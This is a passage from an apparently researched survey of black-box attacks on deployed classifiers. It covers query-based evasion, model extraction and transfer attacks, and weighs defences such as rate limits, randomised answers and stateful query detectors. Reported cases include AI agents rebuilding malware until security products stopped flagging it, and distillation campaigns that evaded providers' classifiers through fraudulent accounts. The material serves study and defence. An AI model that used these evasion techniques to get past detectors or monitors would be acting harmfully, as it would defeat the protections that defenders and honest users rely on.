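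They then tried using only about one day's labels. They trained a rough copy on 100 tweets and ran it on 2,000 more. They submitted only the 1,007 tweets the copy was least certain about, then retrained it. The new copy disagreed with the service on 19% of the test tweets, compared with 31% for a copy trained on the same number of random tweets. This attacker needed only two rounds and chose which tweets to submit but never wrote any, which is much less freedom than the chosen-query model allows.

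The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. The test set contained 100 tweets, and the reported error rates imply that the service labelled 74 of them subjective. A copy that labelled every tweet subjective would have disagreed with the service on only 26, fewer than the copy trained on random tweets did. That copy did worse partly because the researchers tried to keep the error rates on the two labels equal instead of minimising the total. Still, the result is better evidence that careful selection helped than that a day's budget is enough to make a good copy.

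In *Generative Adversarial Networks for Black-Box API Attacks with Limited Training Data*, the same group (Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2019) went further and allowed only 100 labels for training. A copy trained on these disagreed with the service 45% of the time. They then added 100 artificial labeled tweets made by a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce examples that resemble real ones. Disagreement fell to 27.4%, close to the 25.8% they got from 3,000 real labels. With 300 artificial tweets it rose to 31.8%, perhaps because some of the invented labels were wrong.

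Artificial examples give the attacker no new answers from the service, so they can only help it make better use of the labels it has. The 2018 copy had reached about 13% with 5,000 labels, so 25.8% is an easy standard to meet.

The best use of a query budget depends on its size. *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) proposes one strategy for small budgets and another for large ones. An attacker with few queries starts from an input that the classifier accepts, changes it at random and keeps the versions that the classifier still accepts. It makes larger changes while most of its queries succeed and smaller ones when they start to fail. It then blends pairs of accepted inputs to create new attacks. An attacker with more queries tests inputs that lie between accepted and rejected ones, close to the decision boundary, and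 trains a copy of the classifier on the results.

Both strategies aim for many different successful inputs instead of one, because a defender can block an input that appears repeatedly. Sethi and Kantardzic report that such attacks easily evaded classifiers on ten datasets and a Google prediction service. However, they count any input that the classifier accepts as a success, including messages that are useless to a spammer, such as "See you at lunch". Their results therefore show how easily an attacker can map the region that a classifier labels harmless, but do not measure the effort a spammer needs to get an advertisement through.

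### Attacks without queries

In the threshold example, an attacker that gets no answers from the target could train its own classifier on similar data and find a threshold of, say, 0.52. If it expects the target's threshold to be within 0.05 of this, it should submit an input with a value below 0.47, to allow for the difference it can't measure with queries.

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) tested this idea on classifiers that detect malicious PDF files by counting keywords in the file's structure. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removing them might break the file. With full knowledge of a linear classifier, the attacker almost always succeeded after adding five to ten keywords. When it had to use a surrogate trained on only 100 files, it did almost as well.

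In the main experiment the target labelled those 100 files, so the attacker did make some queries. But the results were similar when the surrogate was trained on the files' true labels, because the target classified almost all of them correctly. Hiding an accurate classifier's labels on ordinary files therefore protects little, since an attacker can get mostly the same labels elsewhere. The attacker in these experiments still knew which features the classifier used and what type of model it was, and its 100 files came from the same source as the defender's.

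The surrogate is least reliable on inputs unlike its training data. An attacker who follows its gradient may end up with a strange file that the surrogate labels harmless with high confidence but the target flags. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that favours files resembling known harmless ones. This usually takes more changes, but the surrogate is more reliable on such files because its training data contains many similar examples. The margin in the threshold example serves the same purpose.

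Fenaux and Kerschbaum point out that the usual success rate for transfer attacks is inflated when the attacked network already makes many mistakes. They propose a different score, the square of the success rate minus the square of the network's error rate on unaltered images. ATA, one of the transfer attacks in their survey, succeeded about 80% of the time but scored only 0.52, which implies that the networks it attacked already misclassified about a third of the unaltered images.

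Debenedetti and colleagues call transfer attacks perfectly stealthy but limited in their success. Only the preparation is perfectly stealthy, because a failed attempt is itself a flagged query. Even with a low success rate, though, a transfer attack can collect few flags. At 19%, the lowest rate in the survey, an attacker who can keep trying different images would collect about four flags before the first success, if the attempts are independent. The modified RayS attack collected 79 against the commercial detector. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different networks and different limits on the changes. The low count for transfer attacks also depends on the attacker not minding which image gets through. An attacker who needs a particular image may find that every version prepared on the same surrogate fails for the same reason, and would then have to query the target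 or find a better surrogate.

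## Defences that restrict, blur or watch queries

A defender who has to answer public queries can still choose how much to reveal, how reliably and to whom. Each of the common defences removes one of the chosen-query attacker's advantages, which moves the attacker towards a weaker model of interaction, but it usually also makes the classifier less useful to honest users.

| Defence | What the attacker loses | What honest users lose |
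|---|---|---|
| Return labels without scores | Detailed answers | A measure of how sure the classifier is |
| Limit queries and check accounts | Unlimited queries | Convenience, and capacity for heavy users |
| Give random or misleading answers | Reliable answers | Some correct answers |
| Retrain on queries | A classifier that stays the same | Accuracy, if the attacker's queries mislead the training |
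| Detect related queries | The freedom to send many similar inputs unnoticed | Answers or accounts, after false alarms |

### Fewer answers, with less in each

Hiding the scores stops an attacker from solving equations for a model's parameters, but it may do little to prevent evasion or to increase the number of queries evasion takes. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, ran six attacks on undefended image classifiers. On ImageNet, Square, which uses scores, needed an average of 346 queries, while SurFree, which uses only hard labels, needed 645. On CIFAR-10, which has small images, Square needed 390 and SurFree 167. Both attacks always succeeded on these two datasets.

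Rate limits are often far too high to hinder an attacker. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) reports that Google's Cloud Vision service allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute and charged $1.50 per thousand. In the paper's tests on a CIFAR-10 network, the Boundary Attack needed about 14,720 queries, which would take about eight minutes and cost about $22 at Google's limit and price. A limit of 1,000 queries a day would make the same attack take 15 days, but only if the attacker had a single account.

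Account checks, such as requiring a phone number or a credit card, make an attacker pay for each extra account. They work best with a rule that closes accounts, since the attacker then has to keep buying new ones. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, mention a detector called SEAT that can force an attacker to create up to 65 accounts to copy one model. Whether that deters the attacker depends on the price of an account and the value of the model.

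### Answers that are sometimes wrong

Suppose the classifier flips each label at random with probability p, where p is less than one half, and makes a fresh random choice for every query. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random events, an attacker who takes the majority of n answers to the same query is wrong with probability at most e^(−2n(½ − p)²). To keep this risk at or below α, it is enough to repeat the query

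n = ln(1/α) / (2(½ − p)²)

times, rounded up. The table applies this to a binary search with ten steps. It allows each step a risk of one in a thousand, so the whole search fails at most 1% of the time.

| Probability of a wrong answer | Repeats per step | Queries for the whole search |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 220 |
| 0.25 | 56 | 560 |
| 0.4 | 346 | 3,460 |
| 0.45 | 1,382 | 13,820 |
| 0.49 | 34,539 | 345,390 |

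Randomly flipping labels ruins the service for honest users long before it stops an attacker. If p is the probability that a label is flipped, halving the distance between p and one half quadruples the number of queries the attacker needs. At p = 0.4, the attacker needs a few thousand queries, which is still feasible in many settings. Honest users query only once, so they get a flipped label 40% of the time.

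Flipping labels also helps a spammer who makes no effort to evade the filter. If the filter flips one label in ten, a spammer who sends an unchanged advertisement to a million addresses gets about 100,000 copies through.

The defender can make repeated queries useless by making the noise depend on the input. It could apply a secret function to each email and flip the label whenever the output falls in a certain range, so that the same email always gets the same answer. But the attacker can send slightly different emails. Changing the greeting rarely changes a filter's true verdict, but it does change the secret function's output, so the attacker can take a majority vote over 22 variants as easily as over 22 copies. The vote becomes unreliable only near the boundary, where small changes do affect the verdict. If the defender makes the same choice about flipping for all similar emails, it has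 built another deterministic classifier, with extra mistakes that the attacker can find.

A defender can add noise only near the boundary, where few honest users would notice it. Suppose the classifier flags inputs that score above a secret threshold t, but answers at random when the score is within 0.01 of t. The attacker can no longer locate t exactly, but it doesn't need to, because the classifier still labels every input that scores below t − 0.01 as harmless. The attacker only has to change its input slightly more than it would without the noise.

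A defender can also give suspected attackers misleading answers. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) considered this in *Blacklight* but decided against it. Inventing plausible wrong answers takes more computation and record-keeping than refusing to answer, and the defender must take care not to give a real attacker a correct answer by accident.

### Does randomness provably help?

Battista Biggio, Giorgio Fumera and Fabio Roli recommended randomised classifiers as a defence in a 2010 paper on systems that combine several classifiers. The reasoning, as Nelson and colleagues summarise it, is that an attacker learns little about the underlying probabilities from each answer, so evasion should take more queries. Nelson and colleagues thought this plausible but unproven, and listed it as an open problem. The attacker's goal also needs a new definition, because the same input may get through on one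 attempt and not on the next. They suggested that the attacker should weigh how much to change the input against its chance of success.

Noise that flips each answer independently with a fixed probability p gives little protection, because the attacker can repeat each query and take the majority answer. An attack that makes Q queries on the noiseless classifier still works, with a risk of failure of at most α, if the attacker sends each query ln(Q/α)/(2(½ − p)²) times. In Lowd and Meek's tests, the lowest median number of queries for any attack was 9,000. With p = 0.1 and a 1% risk of failure, the attacker would send each of those queries 43 times, making 387,000 queries. That is a real burden for a spammer, but the multiplier grows only with the logarithm of Q, so this noise never turns a polynomial attack into an exponential one. The argument doesn't cover classifiers whose answers approach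 a coin flip near the boundary.

Vorobeychik and Li studied a defender who trains several classifiers and picks one at random for each input. If two classifiers disagree on a fraction Δ of inputs and the defender uses the first with probability p, the attacker's best copy has an error of Δ · min(p, 1 − p). For example, if two spam filters disagree on 4% of emails and the defender picks each with equal probability, the copy will disagree with 2% of the answers. The defender can increase this error only by using filters that disagree more, but two accurate filters can't disagree much. If each is wrong about 1% of emails, they disagree on at most 2%, so the copy's error is at most 1%.

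Their experiments on Enron email showed the same limit. They trained two filters on separate halves of the features and switched between them at random, which made copying noticeably harder. With more training data, the filters became more alike and the advantage faded. They also found that a defender should usually either mix two classifiers evenly or use only the better one. An even mix is best against attacks on specific targets, and the better classifier alone is typically best against indiscriminate attacks.

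Vorobeychik and Li present this as an answer to the open problem, but their theorem is about copying a classifier, and Nelson and colleagues had asked how many membership queries an attacker needs to evade one.

### Retraining on the attacker's queries

A defender who retrains on incoming queries changes the classifier while the attacker is still measuring it, but someone has to supply the correct labels. For example, a defender might recognise a spammer's test emails and label them all as spam. Many of them lie on the harmless side of the boundary, because the spammer started from an ordinary message and changed it a few words at a time. The retrained filter may stop the spammer's final email, but it will also start to flag ordinary messages that resemble the tests.

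Nelson and colleagues point out that causing these false positives is itself an attack on the learner. A spammer's competitor, or anyone who wants customers to distrust the filter, could send such queries just to cause them. They asked, but did not answer, whether a classifier that keeps retraining will settle on the true boundary, and how fast, or whether an attacker can mislead it and evade it at the same time.

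### Recognising a series of related queries

An attacker using query-based evasion must send many slightly different versions of one input, while honest customers mostly send unrelated inputs. A stateful detector, such as the monitor that Eykholt and colleagues tested, stores past queries and acts when too many new queries resemble them.

Chen and colleagues built such a detector for images. A neural network converts each image into 256 numbers, and similar-looking images, including rotated or brightened copies, get similar numbers. The detector stores these numbers for each account. For each new query, it calculates the average distance to the 50 most similar queries stored for that account, and if this falls below a threshold, the operator closes the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the training images if customers sent them in random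 order.

Both standard attacks the researchers tried still succeeded every time against the detector, but the Boundary Attack set off 288 detections per success and NES set off 6,377. In both cases that is one detection for about every 51 queries. The detector needs 50 stored queries before it can flag anything, so it was catching each new account almost as early as it could. The researchers then designed attacks that disguised the queries. The most effective one succeeded 76% of the time and still used up 97 accounts.

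An attacker could try to avoid detection by waiting for old queries to drop out of the record. If the service keeps queries for 100 hours, an attack that requires 97 such waits takes more than a year. If the service keeps the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can push out the old ones with random images, but at Google's prices this raises the cost of one evasion from about $20 to about $1,500.

This protection depends on accounts being expensive. Li, Shan and colleagues assume that they are cheap, and their detector, Blacklight, compares each query with those from all accounts. Comparing one large image with a million others, pixel by pixel, took them 23 minutes, so Blacklight stores a compact fingerprint of each image:

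1. It rounds the numbers that make up the image to a few levels, which removes most tiny changes.
2. It slides a window of 20 or 50 numbers along the image and uses a hash function, together with a secret random value, to turn the contents of each window into a code.
3. It keeps 50 of the codes, those with the highest values, as the fingerprint.
4. It flags the query if more than 25 of its codes match those of any one stored fingerprint.

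A small colour image contains 3,072 numbers, so it has 3,053 windows of length 20. Changing one number affects at most 20 windows, less than 1% of them, so the fingerprint usually stays the same or nearly the same. The attacker can't calculate the fingerprint because they don't know the secret value.

Blacklight detected every attack in a test with five attack methods and four sets of images. It usually needed two to seven queries, but the Boundary Attack took 19 to 48. It flagged between 62% and 100% of the queries in each attack and fewer than 0.1% of legitimate queries. When it refused to answer flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Blacklight clears its records once a day to save space, but even the fastest attack would have taken about three years if the attacker had stopped at each refusal and resumed the next day.

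Refusing a query also harms honest customers less than closing their accounts, because a false alarm loses them only one answer. But refusal works only if the detector flags most of the attack's queries. Chen and colleagues' detector clears its record after each detection, so it flagged less than 2% of the queries in the same test. When it only refused those queries, 78% to 100% of attacks succeeded.

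### Attackers who adapt to the detector

Li, Shan and colleagues tested Blacklight against attackers who knew about it, and it still worked. But Feng, Fawaz and colleagues soon reported, in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), that adaptive attackers raised their success rate against recent detectors of this kind, including Blacklight, from almost 0% to almost 100% on several image datasets, within reasonable query budgets. The earlier image defences had also passed their designers' own tests before other researchers broke them.

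The obvious response is to make the detector more sensitive, so that it also flags queries that are only loosely similar. Hooda and colleagues examined how this affects honest users. They proved an upper limit on the share of attack queries that a detector can catch at a given false positive rate, and the limit falls as the false positive rate falls. The theorem is weak because its limit drops well below 100% only if the attacker's changes are about as large as the average difference between two honest images, and attackers normally make much smaller changes. Their measurements on up to a million images are more informative. Blacklight and a similar detector called PIHA could catch more attack queries only by flagging more honest ones, and this trade-off got worse as the attacker spread its queries further apart.

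Even a detector with a low false positive rate can flag many legitimate queries. A service that receives a million queries a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them makes 1,000 mistakes a day. If an attacker sends 100 of those queries and the detector catches them all, ten out of every eleven flagged queries are legitimate. If false alarms are independent, a customer who sends 1,000 queries has a 63% chance of setting off at least one, which is far too high if the penalty is a closed account. In practice they aren't independent, because some customers have good reasons to send similar images all day.

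More recent detectors therefore look for a second sign of an attack besides similarity. Li, Zhang and colleagues proposed a detector in 2024 that links each query to the most similar earlier one and evaluates the whole cluster of linked queries. An attack produces a large cluster even if no two queries in it are suspiciously close. They report that adaptive attacks succeeded 4% of the time against this detector, compared with 78% against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA, and that it wrongly flagged 0.04% of legitimate queries. It needed about 20 queries to detect an attack, roughly four times as many as the older detectors.

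They also retested Blacklight on ordinary attacks and found that it detected less than its designers had reported. It caught 71% of attack queries on average, but only 3% of those from the Boundary Attack on ImageNet, compared with 95% in the original test. The attacker in the original test wanted a particular wrong label, while any wrong label would do in the retest. Even so, the difference shows how much a detector's figures can depend on the details of the attack.

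*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) deals with customers who send similar images, such as stills from a security camera. Its detector collects similar queries, then in effect tests for adaptivity by checking whether the classifier's scores for them are correlated over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift in one direction, whereas Lee, Fang and Chang expect the scores for camera stills to vary without a trend.

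They tested this on a stream that mixed attacks with ordinary ImageNet pictures and camera stills. On average, 42% of the queries that Blacklight flagged were not part of an attack, compared with 6% for the new detector. These are shares of flagged queries, so they can't be compared with false positive rates of 0.1%. In another test, the new detector raised no false alarms on series of camera stills, while Blacklight flagged every series of highly similar images. A camera filming a sunset might still trigger a false alarm, since its scores could drift as well.

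Lee and colleagues report that their detector withstands the adaptive attacks of 2023, as Li, Zhang and colleagues reported of theirs. Both claims come from the detectors' own designers, and Blacklight's designers had similar results before Feng and colleagues attacked it. As of 2026, stateful detectors are effective against attackers who don't know about them, but how well they work against attackers who do is unsettled.

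### Attackers who have a copy

None of these defences can stop an attacker who has a good copy of the classifier from searching for an evasion on that copy and submitting only the final result. A detector that looks for related queries then has no earlier queries from the search to compare it with.

Blacklight detects attacks less reliably when they use fewer queries. Li, Shan and colleagues simulated more efficient attacks by keeping only a few queries from each recorded attack. Blacklight detected 89% to 100% of these attacks with 50 queries each, depending on the method, and 31% to 100% with ten.

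The attacker may also be able to build its copy without being noticed. Stateful detectors can recognise extraction methods that use many variations on the same input. But an attacker can train a copy on unrelated, ordinary inputs, as Shi and colleagues did with tweets, and these look like legitimate traffic. Query limits slow this copying, and random answers make the copy less accurate, but a useful classifier has to give its customers mostly correct labels, and the attacker needs those same labels for training.

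Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can't detect transfer attacks, and they suggest combining it with a classifier that is harder to attack in this way. To make one, they trained a network on evasions prepared on several other networks. Two untargeted transfer attacks succeeded 59% and 74% of the time against an ordinary network, but 16% and 14% of the time against the new one. The new network misclassified about as many unaltered images (14.6%), so the attacks had almost stopped working. But the ordinary network misclassified only 7.8% of unaltered images. The combination also assumes that the attacker has only a surrogate. Chen and colleagues concede that their defence is no longer effective if the attacker obtains the model's actual weights.

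## Which deployed systems answer an attacker's queries

A defender needs to restrict or blur answers only if attackers can use them. Attackers can use them when five conditions hold: they can submit inputs, they can build a real object for each input, they can see the decision, the decision is prompt and truthful, and queries are cheap and draw no attention. Deployed systems differ widely on these conditions, and the evidence is stronger for some systems than for others. Companies have documented attackers repeatedly querying hosted AI models and malware detectors. For spam filters and content moderation, the best evidence comes from researchers' demonstrations. For payment fraud, network intrusion detection and passenger screening, the attacks are plausible scenarios based on what an outsider can see of each system.

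### Spam filters

Anyone can send an email, so a spammer can test any text they write against a spam filter. With a test account at the recipient's webmail provider, the spammer sees the filter's decision within seconds. If the provider uses the same filter for all users, this comes close to the chosen-query model with hard labels. Nelson and colleagues note that attackers open several accounts or send their test messages slowly to avoid suspicion, which takes extra effort.

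A test account reveals little about a personal filter, which learns from one user's mail. John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, attacked this kind of filter in 2004. According to a BBC article quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he sent himself the same message 10,000 times, each with a fixed number of random words added. He used the messages that got through to train a second, "evil" filter, which learned the words that helped them get past the first.

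Without feedback, such attacks succeeded only 0.04% of the time, according to a history of spam filtering on the website 150sec. That is four messages in 10,000, but an attacker who knows which four got through can still use them. If each contained 50 added words, the words that got them through are among at most 200, and the attacker can try new combinations of these instead of searching the whole dictionary.

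Unlike Graham-Cumming, who could check his own inbox, a spammer can't see whether a message reached a stranger's. 150sec describes how spammers got around this with tracking pixels, invisible images that a mail program fetches from the sender's server when someone opens the message. If each test message has its own pixel, the server's records show which ones someone opened. If the server receives no request, the filter may have caught the message or the recipient may have ignored it. Mail programs now often ask before loading remote images, which cuts off this feedback. The article presents tracking pixels as common among spammers but doesn't identify a campaign that used them to probe a filter.

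Some people thought the 10,000 test emails were unnecessary. *spam classification breaker* (Graham-Cumming, 2004) quotes a mailing-list message in which Skip Montanaro suggests taking words from the recipient's web pages and public posts instead. This needs no queries, but it works only for people who write in public, and the spammer has to choose different words for each recipient.

Spammers can also get the filtering software. Boing Boing's *Spam ecosystem breeding hardier UCE* (2003) claims that they acquired the tools used against them and adjusted their messages accordingly. A downloaded copy of a filter with fixed rules gives the same answers as the original, but a copy of a personal filter is only a surrogate because it hasn't learned from the recipient's mail.

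### Malware detectors

A malware author can buy an antivirus product and run it on their own computer. If the product works offline, the vendor can't count the queries or close an account. The author can write and compile as many programs as they like and see each verdict at once, so all five conditions hold. Vendors can reduce this advantage by moving part of the detection to their own servers, where they can observe the queries.

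Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) documents an attack that used detectors' verdicts in this way. The company found that an espionage group had used its AI model, Claude, to automate much of the group's work. It links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking operation. The group's AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware. If they did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer flagged it. The group prepared the malware for use against its targets only after it evaded detection.

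This was an adaptive, problem-driven search with hard labels, since the group changed real programs and checked the results. But it's unclear from Anthropic's account whether the group tested its malware on purchased copies of security products or got the verdicts some other way. Security products combine machine learning with signatures of known malware, and it's unclear from this case which of these the group evaded.

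The group also designed some of its malware to stop the victim's computer from installing security updates. The computer then keeps running the version of the detector that the group tested, so the answers the group got from testing still hold there after the vendor retrains the detector.

### Payment fraud

A criminal with a stolen card can attempt a payment and see within seconds whether it goes through. They can choose the amount, the shop and the time, but not the cardholder's past purchases, which a fraud detector may compare with the payment. They also can't be sure that a refusal came from the detector, because the owner may have cancelled the card or reached its limit.

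The main obstacle is that the bank may block a card after refusing a payment. As in the egg puzzle, a criminal with few cards would start with small amounts and work upwards. However, this finds the detector's limit only if the limit is the same for every card, and a detector that uses the card's recent history would probably detect the steadily increasing payments.

A fraudulent payment that goes through already makes the criminal money, unlike a test email that a spammer sends to their own inbox. The criminal therefore has little reason to locate the classifier's boundary exactly. Criminals do try stolen cards on small purchases, but mainly to find out whether the cards still work. The best model for this attacker allows few queries and imposes a high penalty for each one that is flagged.

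### Content moderation

Someone who uploads a picture to a social network can see whether the network removes it. Posting takes little effort, but a violation can get the account banned, so the model that counts flagged queries separately fits best. Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated an attack under this model on a commercial detector of sexual images. If a social network buys its detector from a commercial service, an attacker could become a customer of the same service, make all the test queries there and post only the final picture. This would work only if the network and the attacker used the detector with the same settings.

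A network can also leave a post up and show it to fewer people. The author then sees only a low number of views, which could have other causes. Suppose a post normally reaches 200 people on average and the network secretly halves this. If the standard deviation equals the average in both cases, the author needs about 40 posts of each version to have an 80% chance of noticing the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. An attack that needs ten such comparisons would take hundreds of posts. Checking from a second account whether the post still appears in searches may give a quicker answer, but it doesn't reveal every way of reducing the post's audience.

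### Network intrusion detection

An intruder can send traffic to a company's network and has some freedom to vary it. For detectors that monitor the programs on a single computer, Nelson and colleagues give the examples of adding instructions that do nothing, replacing a system call with an equivalent one, and choosing a different exploit. The intruder can therefore build many test inputs, but normally can't see how the detector labels them.

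Intruders inside a network may learn more. The group that Anthropic investigated also monitored its malware in victims' networks and replaced it when security products flagged it. An intruder can learn about the security software on those computers this way, but not about a separate system that watches the network's traffic. Each detection also alerts the defender, and the intruder may lose its access.

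An attacker could buy the same intrusion detector and test it privately, as with an antivirus product. But many intrusion detectors learn what is normal on the network they protect, so a copy trained elsewhere has a different decision boundary. The attacker can use the purchased copy only as a surrogate, so the most fitting threat model is a transfer attack with little or no feedback from the deployed detector.

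### Passenger screening

Attackers can query systems that screen travellers for terrorists, even though these systems allow very few attempts at an attack and a failed attack can end in prison or death. The queries can be ordinary trips. Suppose an airport uses a fixed rule, based on bookings and travel histories, to select passengers for a thorough search. A group could send ten members on trips with nothing illegal in their luggage and note which of them are searched. Each query costs a plane ticket. The group doesn't need to learn the rule, because it can assign the attack to members who weren't searched.

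The group can't freely choose an input's features, since each input is a person with a history. A member who is already on a watch list also risks arrest on the trial trip. If the authorities discreetly watch flagged passengers instead of searching them, the group can't tell from an uneventful trip whether its member was flagged.

Randomness helps this defender much more than it helps a spam filter. Suppose security staff also search 20% of the remaining passengers at random. A member who has passed through unsearched on every trial trip still has a 20% chance of being searched on the day of the attack, and if five members travel, the chance that staff search at least one of them is 67%. More trial trips don't reduce this risk. A spammer can send a blocked message again, but these attackers may not get a second attempt. Staff also still search everyone the rule selects, because the random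 searches are in addition to those.

### Hosted AI models

Companies sell access to hosted language models so that customers can query them. A customer can submit any text and see the answer within seconds. The answer contains far more information than a label, which makes it useful for training another model. Developers call this training method distillation and routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Competitors can use it to copy someone else's model, which is called extraction, if they can collect enough answers.

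Since early 2025, the companies that run the leading models have accused competitors of distilling them on a large scale. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that OpenAI said at the time that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, was among those it investigated. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that in February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese companies were using "third-party routers" and unauthorised resellers to get around its restrictions.

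Anthropic has published much more detailed figures. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) covers three campaigns disclosed in February, and the company's September report covers later ones.

| Company that Anthropic accuses | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
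| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 273 during ten of those days |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Not stated |

At its peak, the Alibaba campaign made nearly three million exchanges a day, or fewer than 860 per account on average. A limit of 1,000 queries a day per account would therefore have made little difference. Closing accounts also had a limited effect, because Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000. The networks that supply such accounts use false identities and stolen credit cards, and sometimes access keys stolen from legitimate customers, who may then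 pay for the attacker's queries.

Anthropic detected these campaigns only from patterns across many requests. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. One network made detection harder by mixing distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests across more than 20,000 accounts.

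In September 2026, US security agencies published similar warning signs. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), these include round-the-clock use, new subscriptions that quickly reach their usage limits, and coordinated behaviour across accounts.

### Queries that the attacker did not choose

A company that writes prompts to bring out a particular skill fits the chosen-query model, with a very large query budget. But several of the companies apparently learned from inputs that other people chose. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers its answers and saved exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Vorobeychik and Li's attacker copies a spam filter in much the same way.

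According to Anthropic, SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought some of its examples from vendors, who had collected transcripts from services through which people used Claude. This fits the known-example model because the buyer submits no queries and has no account to close. Anthropic can act against the services that record the conversations, but it cannot control who learns from a transcript once it is on sale.

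A provider can make the transcripts less informative. Distillers particularly want the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. This reasoning is more useful for training than the answer alone, much as a score is more informative than a hard label. According to Anthropic, Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. Classifiers that guard language models can reject the vast majority of a persistent attacker's attempts and still let some through, as Anthropic found when one company made over 12,000 test requests.

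### Making the answers less usable

Anthropic claims in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. The measures include tighter control of reasoning data, classifiers that recognise extraction attempts, and faster bans. According to the Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts and says its safety system's false positive rate is below 0.1%.

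Anthropic also caps the usage of persistent abusers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Since 24 September it has charged for some of the requests it blocks, as KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports. The charge makes repeated probing more expensive for attackers who pay their own bills, but those who use stolen cards or keys can pass it on to somebody else. Honest customers may also have to pay for a request blocked by mistake.

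Help Net Security reports that NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend altering the answers given to confirmed distillers and moving suspected ones to weaker models, in both cases without telling them. However, the agencies' own text, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), warns that distillers check the quality of the answers to detect such countermeasures, and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks them. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation has less reason to run such checks, and might use the worse answers without knowing.

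These figures all come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the outcome because it competes with the companies it accuses and uses the campaigns to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Outsiders can't examine its records, and KultureGeek points out that nobody has independently audited the claimed reduction. Anthropic also can't count extraction it doesn't detect, so if distillers learned to avoid detection, its defences would look more successful than they are.

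The advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI supports the general account. The agencies name six Chinese companies, including all those in the table except Xiaomi, and put the total at billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. According to Engadget, OpenAI said that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination to using OpenAI's output to train models at his American company, xAI. The exact counts remain uncertain, but there is strong evidence that competitors can collect large numbers of answers from hosted models.

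### The systems and the five conditions

In the last column, "attack" means a company or government has reported a real attack, "demonstration" means researchers have shown one, and "scenario" means the attack is plausible but undocumented here.

| System | Can submit inputs | Can build the object | Sees the decision | Prompt and truthful | Cheap and unnoticed | Closest interaction model | Evidence |
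|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared webmail filter | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a test account | Yes | Mostly | Chosen queries, hard labels | Demonstration |
| Personal spam filter | Yes | Yes | Only through tracking pixels | Late and incomplete | Mostly | Chosen queries, unreliable answers | Demonstration |
| Malware detector on the attacker's own computer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Chosen queries, no limit | Attack, but source of verdicts unclear |
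| Payment fraud detector | Yes | Partly | Yes, without the reason | Prompt but ambiguous | No, a refusal may cost a card | Small budget, expensive flags | Scenario |
| Content moderation | Yes | Yes | Removal yes, reduced reach rarely | Sometimes | Until the network flags a post | Expensive flags, unreliable answers | Demonstration |
| Network intrusion detector | Yes | Partly | Rarely | No | No | Transfer attack, little feedback | Scenario |
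| Passenger screening | Yes | Hardly | Searches yes, surveillance no | For searches | Only for harmless trial trips | One small batch | Scenario |
| Hosted AI model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Until the provider suspects abuse | Often, with fraudulent accounts | Chosen queries with a large budget, or known examples | Attack |
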